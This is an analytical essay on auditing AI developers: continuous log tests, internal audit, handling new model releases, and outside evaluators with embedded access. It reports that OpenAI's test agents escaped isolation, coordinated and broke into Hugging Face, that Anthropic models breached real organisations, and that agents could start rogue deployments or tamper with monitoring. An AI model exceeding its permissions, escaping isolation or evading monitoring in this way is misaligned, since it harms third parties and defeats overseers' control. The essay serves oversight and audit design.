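| Log | What a program could check | Who could defeat it | Separate record |
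|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (the jobs that run on the company's chips) | Whether every model from a job above a certain size is on the list of models to evaluate | Engineers who run the computers, or a researcher who splits a large job into small ones | Invoices from cloud companies, or electricity use |
| Evaluation runs | Whether every required test ran on the released version of the model before the sign-off | Evaluation staff who delete a run with a worrying score and keep another | Computing records, which would still include the deleted run |
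| Access to model weights | Whether each access had an approval that was still valid | Administrators who can read the files and edit the log | The amount of data leaving the company's network |
| Monitoring coverage | Whether the monitoring software screened every session by an AI agent | The team that decides which sessions need screening, or an agent with permission to change the settings | Computing records of agent sessions |

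The researcher who splits a training job does the same thing as Vasarhelyi's manager with his $1,000 limit. The auditor can catch the researcher the same way, by adding up all the jobs that contributed to one model.

Comparing totals works less well for small jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's chips run for 10 million hours a month and that listed jobs normally account for 93% to 97% of those hours, with crashed jobs and maintenance explaining the rest. An alarm that goes off below 93% would catch an unlisted job of one million hours. It could miss one of 300,000 hours, which is far more than it takes to train the safeguards out of an existing model. The compute log is therefore useful for finding a large new model that nobody reported, but it is a poor way to find a modified copy of an old one.

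Most of the people in the third column already have the access they would need, because running the computers is their job. A developer can make tampering harder by storing copies of the logs on a system that those people cannot change. It could also send the outside auditor a daily fingerprint of each log, which is a short code that a program calculates from the day's entries and the previous day's fingerprint. If someone later changed a single line, the program would produce a different code for that day and every day after it. The auditor can't work out the log's contents from the fingerprint, so the developer would not reveal any secrets. This method would not detect an event that nobody logged, or an entry that someone falsified before the program calculated that day's code.

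The test programs need the same protection. An engineer who can edit the program that compares access to model weights with approvals could make it ignore their own account. The auditor should control the code, keep a record of every change to it, and sometimes stage an unapproved access to check that the program reports it.

### Internal audit at an AI developer

At a listed company, such tests would usually belong to internal audit, a department that examines the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that existing outside checks covered a developer's compliance with its own safety framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance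 about how they manage the most serious risks, and the paper proposes internal audit for that role.

The paper divides the work into three levels and considers how quickly the findings go out of date.

| Level | Examples | How quickly findings age | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether evaluations measure what a model can really do | Quickly | Every three or six months for the highest risks, especially after an incident |
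| System | Access to weights, logging, monitoring | More slowly | Yearly for stable controls, continuous where software can do the testing |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions | Slowest | Yearly |

Continuous auditing fits the system level best because that is where the logs are. An auditor can use it to find out whether the company would notice a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, but she needs to test the model itself to find out how often jailbreaks succeed.

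Gomez and colleagues expect automated tests to spare safety teams much of the burden of frequent audits, because software can collect the evidence without asking anyone. However, the company has to pay for the software and its upkeep, find auditors with the skills to use it, and protect a new collection of sensitive data. They call continuous auditing the least mature of their options and recommend it as a complement to periodic audits. They also warn of "infinite regress", because someone has to audit the audit software.

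Internal auditors have to update their plans as well as their tests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which its model helped but people still directed the operations. In November it disclosed a state-backed campaign in which AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. An internal audit department that had fixed its annual plan in January would probably have given this risk too little time. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires departments to reassess risks at least once a year and recommends doing so every quarter.

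The paper compares an in-house audit department, one run by an outside provider, and a mixture of the two. Employees can work with the most sensitive logs without anything leaving the company, but outsiders may feel that the company is auditing itself. An outside provider looks more independent, but it would need access to secrets and might also be selling the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in specialists for particular audits. This seems sensible for automated tests, since the executive could own the test programs and keep the raw logs in-house. It still depends heavily on the board to protect the executive if the findings delay a release.

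The board could receive an alarm about an unapproved release within days, in time to stop the next one. Customers and regulators would still need an outside auditor, who could rerun the internal auditors' programs on days of her choosing, look at what they changed during the year, and read the alarms they dismissed. Each quarter she could also review the summary of internal risks that New York and Illinois will require, as auditors review quarterly accounts, by questioning staff and comparing the summary with the test results. The auditor would miss some failures, but the state would no longer have to rely on the company alone.

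## Dealing with a new model release between audits

Suppose an auditor gives a developer a clean report on its safety framework for 2025, and in February 2026 the developer releases a more capable model. The report is still accurate for 2025, but customers will read it while deciding whether to trust a model the auditor never examined.

### Four options

The developer and whoever commissions the audit can let the report stand, start an event-triggered review (one prompted by a change or an incident rather than a scheduled date), downgrade the report automatically, or bar the release until a review is complete.

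In SOC 2, the existing report normally stands until the next one, and customers get at most a bridge letter in between. That suits conclusions about routines, which outlast a release, but not conclusions about a model, which can go out of date even without a release. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four language models in September 2025 to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third model from the route Facchini used to access it. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

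Facchini also found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and that they missed their own notice period in both cases that could be checked. This is a single preprint about fairness, and safety test results might go out of date at a different rate. The preference appeared in every model in all three rounds of testing, which suggests that findings about a family of models stay valid longer than findings about one model. An auditor working for the developer, unlike Facchini, can ask for the log of changes.

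In an event-triggered review, the auditor tests only what the change affects and adds the findings to the existing report. This costs less than a new audit and can finish in weeks. But someone has to decide whether a change is big enough to require a review, and a developer that pays for each review has a reason to call its changes small.

An automatic downgrade lowers the report's standing on the day of the release, before anyone has found a fault. This gives the developer a reason to book the review early. If downgrades happen too often, though, readers will stop paying attention to them.

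Barring the release until the new model has been reviewed is the only option that can prevent harm from it. But this delays the product by the length of the review while rivals keep releasing theirs, and it pressures the auditor to finish by the launch date. A strict bar could even delay an update that fixes a safety problem.

### Brundage and colleagues' proposal

Brundage and colleagues made the fullest proposal for combining these options in a January 2026 paper. Under their proposal, slow-changing areas such as governance would get a deep review once or twice a year, while fast-changing ones would be monitored automatically. Training runs, further training, releases and incidents would each trigger a review, in which the auditor would check whether the controls worked and whether the decisions were appropriate. The monitoring software would raise an alert if the deployed system moved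 outside the limits the auditor had certified.

Under one proposal, each certificate would state what counts as a material change and the conditions the certificate rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. When a material change happens, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until a review is complete. Companies would warn their auditors of coming changes, and an oversight body might run a public page showing the current status of each company's audit.

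Settings belong on that list because changing them can make a model riskier without any further training. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". A developer might give the model a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some customers' requests to a different model. An audit of the old configuration would then accurately describe a system that customers no longer use.

How much of this an auditor can do depends on the AI Assurance Level of her engagement.

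| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When they thought it would be feasible | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already, with early pilots done | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the company did not mention |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in methods and in protecting secrets | Problems in systems outside her sample; hidden training runs |
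| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, an auditor checks that customers are using the same model the auditor tested. The proposal's most direct response to a new release, automatic downgrading, is part of the third level, which depends on a kind of audit that was not yet feasible.

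Brundage and colleagues also admit that there is no agreed test for a material change. Financial auditors have working thresholds for materiality, but AI auditors have not settled, for instance, how large a gain in capability should reopen a certificate. Without a test, the developer and the auditor will argue at every launch about whether the change is material.

### What the EU requires when a model changes

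The European Union has come close to writing a test. Companies can use its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers the most advanced models. Before putting such a model on the EU market, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

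The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The chapter's examples include:

- one of the listed conditions coming true;
- a material change in what the model can do, through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- a material change in how people use the model;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
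- new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate.

If the developer changes a model deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version on the market. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also understands the process to apply before a new model or a significant update. A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

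That last phrase means that the model is no riskier than a reference model. It must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. A developer therefore can't compare each model only with the one before it and let a series of small gains go unexamined.

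The code effectively bars a release until the developer has finished its own assessment, but no outsider has to approve the result. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer may send the AI Office the full report up to 15 working days late if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives a shorter version at once. Because the report is due when a model reaches the market, staff could use a new model internally for months before a report exists.

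### A rule for sorting changes

The table below gives a draft rule that an auditor and a developer could adapt and agree on before the period starts. It borrows the EU's comparison with a reference model, which here means the last model that the auditor reviewed in full.

| Change | What it triggers | Effect on the existing report |
|---|---|---|
| New training run, and the model scores above the reference model on any dangerous-capability test | Full review before release: the auditor checks the release gate, repeats some evaluations and tests the safeguards | Stands for the older models; no release until the review is complete |
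| New training run, with no higher score | Gate check within 10 working days: dated sign-off, evaluation logs, comparison of scores | Stands |
| Further training of a released model | The developer repeats its tests before the update, and the scores decide which of the two rows above applies | Follows that row |
| New tools or permissions, such as running code or using a customer's email | Targeted review before launch, with the evaluations repeated with the tool switched on | Conclusions about that product's abilities are suspended |
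| Wider internal use, such as more agents or access to more systems | Targeted review of access and monitoring, before the change if the agents could reach model weights or the monitoring software | Conclusions about internal use are suspended |
| Weaker safeguards for any group of users | Targeted review before launch, in which the assessors try to get past the new safeguards | Conclusions about safeguards are suspended |
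| Stronger safeguards | Notice to the auditor | Stands |

Because conclusions are suspended individually, a new filter does not cast doubt on what the auditor found about, say, board approvals. The developer classifies its own changes, as cloud providers do under FedRAMP, and the auditor later checks the classifications against the deployment logs. The developer may make an urgent safety fix immediately and have it reviewed afterwards.

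If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor, gains within a test's margin of error can add up without triggering a full review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test is accurate to within 3 points, so only a larger gain triggers a review, and that each of five releases scores 2 points higher than the one before. None of them triggers a review, although the fifth is 10 points above the starting point. If the developer instead compares each release with the last fully reviewed model, the second release triggers a review because it scores 4 points higher.

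Safeguard changes can be hard to classify. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, and only approved organisations can use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). One set of capability tests can cover both, but each needs its own safeguard tests. Giving a much wider group access to Mythos would count as weakening a safeguard, even without a new model release. According to Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic described Fable 5.2's cyber and biology safeguards as just as robust as before, with fewer unnecessary blocks. Both a better filter and a looser one would produce fewer blocks, so the auditor should treat the change as a possible weakening until she has tested it.

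### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic made at least 13 releases between 5 February and 9 November 2026, counting each Fable and Mythos pair once. That is one every 23 days on average, compared with one every five and a half weeks in the ten months to June. The table sorts these releases by the draft rule and shows how long readers would wait for a yearly report, assuming the auditor covers the calendar year and reports on 31 March 2027.

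| Release | Date in 2026 | Review under the draft rule | Days from release to the yearly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Full | 419 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | Gate check | 407 |
| Mythos Preview | Early April | Full | About 360 |
| Opus 4.7 | Spring | Targeted | 300 to 360 |
| Opus 4.8 | Around the start of June | Targeted | About 300 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Full | 295 |
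| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Gate check | 274 |
| Opus 5 | July | Targeted | About 250 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | Full | About 210 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Targeted | About 190 |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | By 9 November | Gate check for each | At least 142 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Full | 142 |

The sorting relies on public information, so an auditor with the test scores might place some models differently. Smaller models get the gate checks. Epoch AI gives Sonnet 4.6 a score of 153 on its capabilities index, against 156 for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 is much worse at cyber tasks than the company's Opus models of the time. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 get a full review because Anthropic found that their cyber abilities were the strongest overall of any model it had released.

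The Opus models from 4.7 onwards fall in between. They were probably less dangerous than the Mythos models, but Anthropic sold them to the general public, so a review of Mythos Preview under "strictly limited distribution" would not have shown whether the Opus models' safeguards were enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model was generally stronger at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 and weaker than Mythos 5, and that its safeguards would resemble Fable 5's. Because the model and its safeguards changed at the same time, the auditor would need to test them together.

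With only a yearly report, readers would first learn in March 2027 whether Anthropic had followed its release controls when it launched Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. By then, a flaw in those controls could have affected 12 more releases. Under the draft rule, the auditor would report findings on Opus 4.6 by launch day. The board could then have any flaw fixed before Sonnet 4.6 came out 12 days later, or hold that release back.

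Automatic downgrading would have worked badly at this pace. The EU chapter gives 20 working days, or four weeks, as an appropriate time for most evaluations of one kind of risk. If every release had downgraded the whole report for four weeks, the report would have been downgraded for well over half of 2026 and of little use to readers. Under the draft rule, only particular conclusions would lapse, and for the five biggest releases the developer would have to wait instead.

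The company could lose up to 20 weeks over the year to that wait. It would lose less time if the assessors started on a nearly finished version while it prepared the launch. The assessors would then have to check that the final version was the same model, or repeat some tests.

In theory, the assessors' workload is manageable for one developer. Suppose, hypothetically, that a full review takes three people 20 working days, a targeted review takes two people 10 days, and a gate check takes one person 3 days.

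| Work in the year | Number | Person-days each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Targeted reviews of releases | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Gate checks | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Targeted reviews of new tools, internal use and safeguards (one a month) | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| All event reviews | 25 | | 632 |

At 220 working days a year, this would take about three people working full time. A full review of all 13 releases would take 780 person-days, not counting the other changes. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, 13 engagements at their first level would cost $3.9 million to $7.8 million, and five would cost $1.5 million to $3 million.

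The real load would probably be heavier than three people could handle, because releases cluster. In September the assessors would have had a full review and a targeted one within weeks of each other. They would also have to read each model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts Fable 5's card at 319 pages, and he had recently worked through similar documents for three other models. At 20 pages an hour, a card that long takes two working days. The yearly audit of everything else would add to this load, and the auditor would spend part of it looking for changes that the developer had sorted wrongly or never reported.

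### The summer 2026 incidents

The draft rule would have missed the best-known incident of the summer. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

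Nothing in the table would have prompted a review. OpenAI had not released a model that week, and the agents reached systems they had no permission to use. The table therefore needs another row for any case where a model or agent gets access the company did not intend. The row should also cover credible outside reports, because the victim announced this attack four days before OpenAI traced it. The auditor would suspend her conclusions about isolating and monitoring agents and leave the others in place.

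METR's investigation was in effect an event-triggered review, published 37 days after OpenAI's finding. A yearly report issued on 31 March 2027 would have come 263 days after the attack began.

An incident at one company can also undermine conclusions about another, which is why the EU chapter includes incidents involving "a similar model". Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Its August Risk Report raised a risk rating, as described earlier. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the system card again cited increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber tests. The company had released several models between April and the end of July, and an assessor who read the test logs during those release reviews might have noticed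 the breaches sooner, but only if the logs showed that the targets were real.

The other test case is access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, so an event review that began only with the report would have started 84 days late. A developer releasing models at Anthropic's pace would have shipped three or four in that time.

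Under the EU chapter, a signatory must send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, except in exceptional circumstances. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. For the attack on Hugging Face, they would have ended on 25 July if OpenAI first suspected its agents on 20 July. The reports go to European authorities, so the chapter would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

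The 84 days alone do not show whether the developer was slow to discover the access or slow to report it. Better monitoring would help with slow discovery, and a deadline would help with slow reporting. An auditor should therefore record when each incident happened, when the company first had evidence of it, and when it told the people affected. She should take the second date from the alerts and internal messages, since a company that delayed its report for weeks would have a reason to claim it found out later. If she relies on the company's notices, she will learn of an incident only when the company is ready to disclose it. An assessor who already works inside the company could read the alerts as they arrive.

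## Giving outside assessors standing access

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let embedded evaluators in. Before then, outsiders who had access to more than a company's public products usually had a fixed task and a few weeks or months to do it. METR had done more of this work than most.

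### Four companies over four weeks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* seems to be the closest anyone has come to a period-of-time report on AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after the period ended. METR assessed how each company used AI agents internally, not how one model behaved before a launch, so it could repeat the exercise at intervals whatever the companies were releasing.

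Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working out an answer. The companies also explained how their staff used and monitored AI agents and how fast their models were improving. METR tested the models, wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on which confidential facts it could publish, and then wrote the public report.

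METR mainly asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected agents to become much more capable of this within months.

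METR disclosed the exercise's limits. Any company could leave unannounced until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company dropped out. The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only where it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it admits that its need for good relations with them affected such decisions. But the companies could not veto the public report, unlike some of METR's earlier evaluations, and METR stands by its conclusions.

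The dates make METR's assessment look more like a Type II report than it is. METR relied on its own tests, information from the companies and published material, and did not check whether a particular control had worked every time it was used in the window. There would have been few occasions to check, since a developer that releases a model every five and a half weeks would use its release gate at most once in 29 days.

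METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It may already have been under way by 23 November; METR's *Updates* page listed no second report that day, but it omits the first report too. If the second window closed on 16 December and METR again took 64 days to report, the newest evidence in the first report would be 339 days old when the second came out. Neither report would cover the 246 days between the windows.

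### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. For the earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not. This varied in later reviews. The February 2026 report's section on automated research relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not publish. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate.

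In these reviews, METR assesses whether the evidence is adequate, whether the analysis is rigorous and what Anthropic could do to reduce the risk. These questions, the closest thing METR has to criteria, suit a review of an argument but do not give a company a fixed standard to meet.

The most recent review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August 2026 Risk Report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, and Anthropic had released at least three newer models by then.

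METR had read both the public and private versions of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

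The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ETV Bharat. Nobody could have established this from the public version alone.

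### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November review was part of a larger piece of work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results seven days later. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow progress.

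Much of the data was more sensitive than anything in a normal pre-release test. METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

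| Question | METR's answer | How sure METR was |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are models improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast | It would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times |
| How fast have benchmark scores grown since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times as fast | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How much of the current speed-up comes from using AI? | Around 80% | Very uncertain |
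| Did faster growth in training compute cause it? | No | Confident |
| Will a bottleneck slow progress in the next 12 months? | No evidence of a significant one | Not confident, as its view changed several times |

METR says the speed-up might be overstated because the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight because people answered them quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

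Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because METR had access to newer models that Anthropic had not released, and included them.

The public can check less of the evidence than the assessor can. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

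Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show rival developers how to go faster. The second argument has some merit, because a faster race could increase the risks that METR was studying. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decided how much was necessary. Someone else could see the full version without Anthropic publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company, and a regulator could request the full version in confidence.

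### From the September pledges to the contracts

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Anthropic then named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

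On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's voluntary steps, which include a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The accord is one page long and doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could probably fulfill the pledge by hiring one evaluator for one week.

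Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, cited two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Staff would probably speak less freely with a colleague in the room, and the second restriction would have made it very hard for a small organisation like METR to assess four companies at the same time.

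Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

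Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stayed off limits. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

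METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. NPR had reported that Faculty's evaluators would have employee-like access too, but by 15 October Anthropic was describing every partnership except METR's as early and more limited.

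OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares two of those terms with two of Anthropic's.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Ongoing | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
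| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | One review | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

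METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, the remaining assessor, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

Apollo's agreement has a rule similar to SOC 2's rule on inquiry. Apollo cannot publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Requiring more than one person's word is reasonable, but OpenAI could use the rule to keep an employee's accurate warning out of the report when the only other proof is in files Apollo cannot see.

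Critics said these agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the team's members and chooses which employees they may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz, who welcomed the choice of assessors, pointed out that they get no access to the company's Slack messages. He also noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as a compliance review would.

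As of late November, METR does not seem to have published anything under its October terms with Anthropic. McCandlish described the 11-week study as separate from the embedded programme, and Anthropic had much wider redaction rights in it. The narrower redaction rights in the October terms won't really be tested until METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would prefer to withhold.

### Compared with a Type II report

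| | SOC 2 Type II report | METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR's study inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Set in advance by the AICPA | METR's own question about rogue deployments | METR's own questions about the speed of research |
| Period | Usually 6 or 12 months | 29 days | 11 weeks of work, with a conclusion as of October 2026 and data from earlier years |
| Tests | Instances of each control, often a sample | Tests of models, and information from the companies | Internal data, surveys and about 15 interviews |
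| Opinion | One of four standard forms | A judgement in METR's own words | A judgement with ranges |
| What the company can stop | It can end the engagement or keep the report to itself, but cannot edit the findings | It could leave silently or remove its confidential information | It could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Who sees the whole report | Customers, under a non-disclosure agreement | Only METR saw all the private reports | METR and Anthropic |

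The companies' power to stop a report matters less in SOC 2 than it might appear from the table, because customers expect a report every year and would ask why one had not arrived. Nobody outside METR and the companies was expecting the Frontier Risk Report, so a company could withdraw without outsiders noticing. METR could fix this by publishing the list of companies it invites before it starts.

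METR also uses "qualified" differently from an accountant, applying it to its statement about redactions when the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

The criteria may be the easiest part to improve. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims and report the results publicly, which is similar to an auditor testing management's assertion. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo already lists four such claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A company could still get a good result by choosing only claims it could easily support, so someone else would need a say in which claims are tested.

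### What each can find

Evaluators with standing access can examine models and practices that tests of the finished product miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo earns money from this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right. Tests of finished models are also often rushed. SecureBio reported that it had agreed to five business days for its evaluation of OpenAI's Astra and got four.

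Assessors with standing access can also ask again when the first answer is incomplete. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. An evaluator with her own access to the logs could have started looking in July. At Anthropic, METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so a shorter visit might well have led to a different conclusion.

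Assessors with access can still have more material than they can read. The Hugging Face investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents for this reason, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Six METR employees at Anthropic cannot read everything either. They will presumably follow whatever looks most worrying, which is a good way to find serious problems but doesn't show how often ordinary controls fail. An auditor can estimate that rate from a random sample, although the upper bound is sometimes uncomfortably high.

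Silence from an embedded evaluator is also hard to interpret. If METR spent a year at Anthropic and published nothing about access to model weights, a reader could not tell whether METR had checked all 250 requests and found every approval in order, or had never looked. A Type II report would list the control, the test and the result, and it would be due on a known date whatever the auditor found.

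Evaluators who share an office with the staff may also become reluctant to embarrass them. METR and Redwood have said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. Auditors also depend on their clients, but they can point to a standard form of opinion when a client complains.

A company could use both embedded evaluators and a yearly auditor. The evaluators could carry out the reviews that a release or an incident triggers, and keep their own dated list of models, incidents and changes to safeguards. The auditor could compare that list with the company's. She would still have to test the controls herself, but she would have a record that the company's managers did not write.

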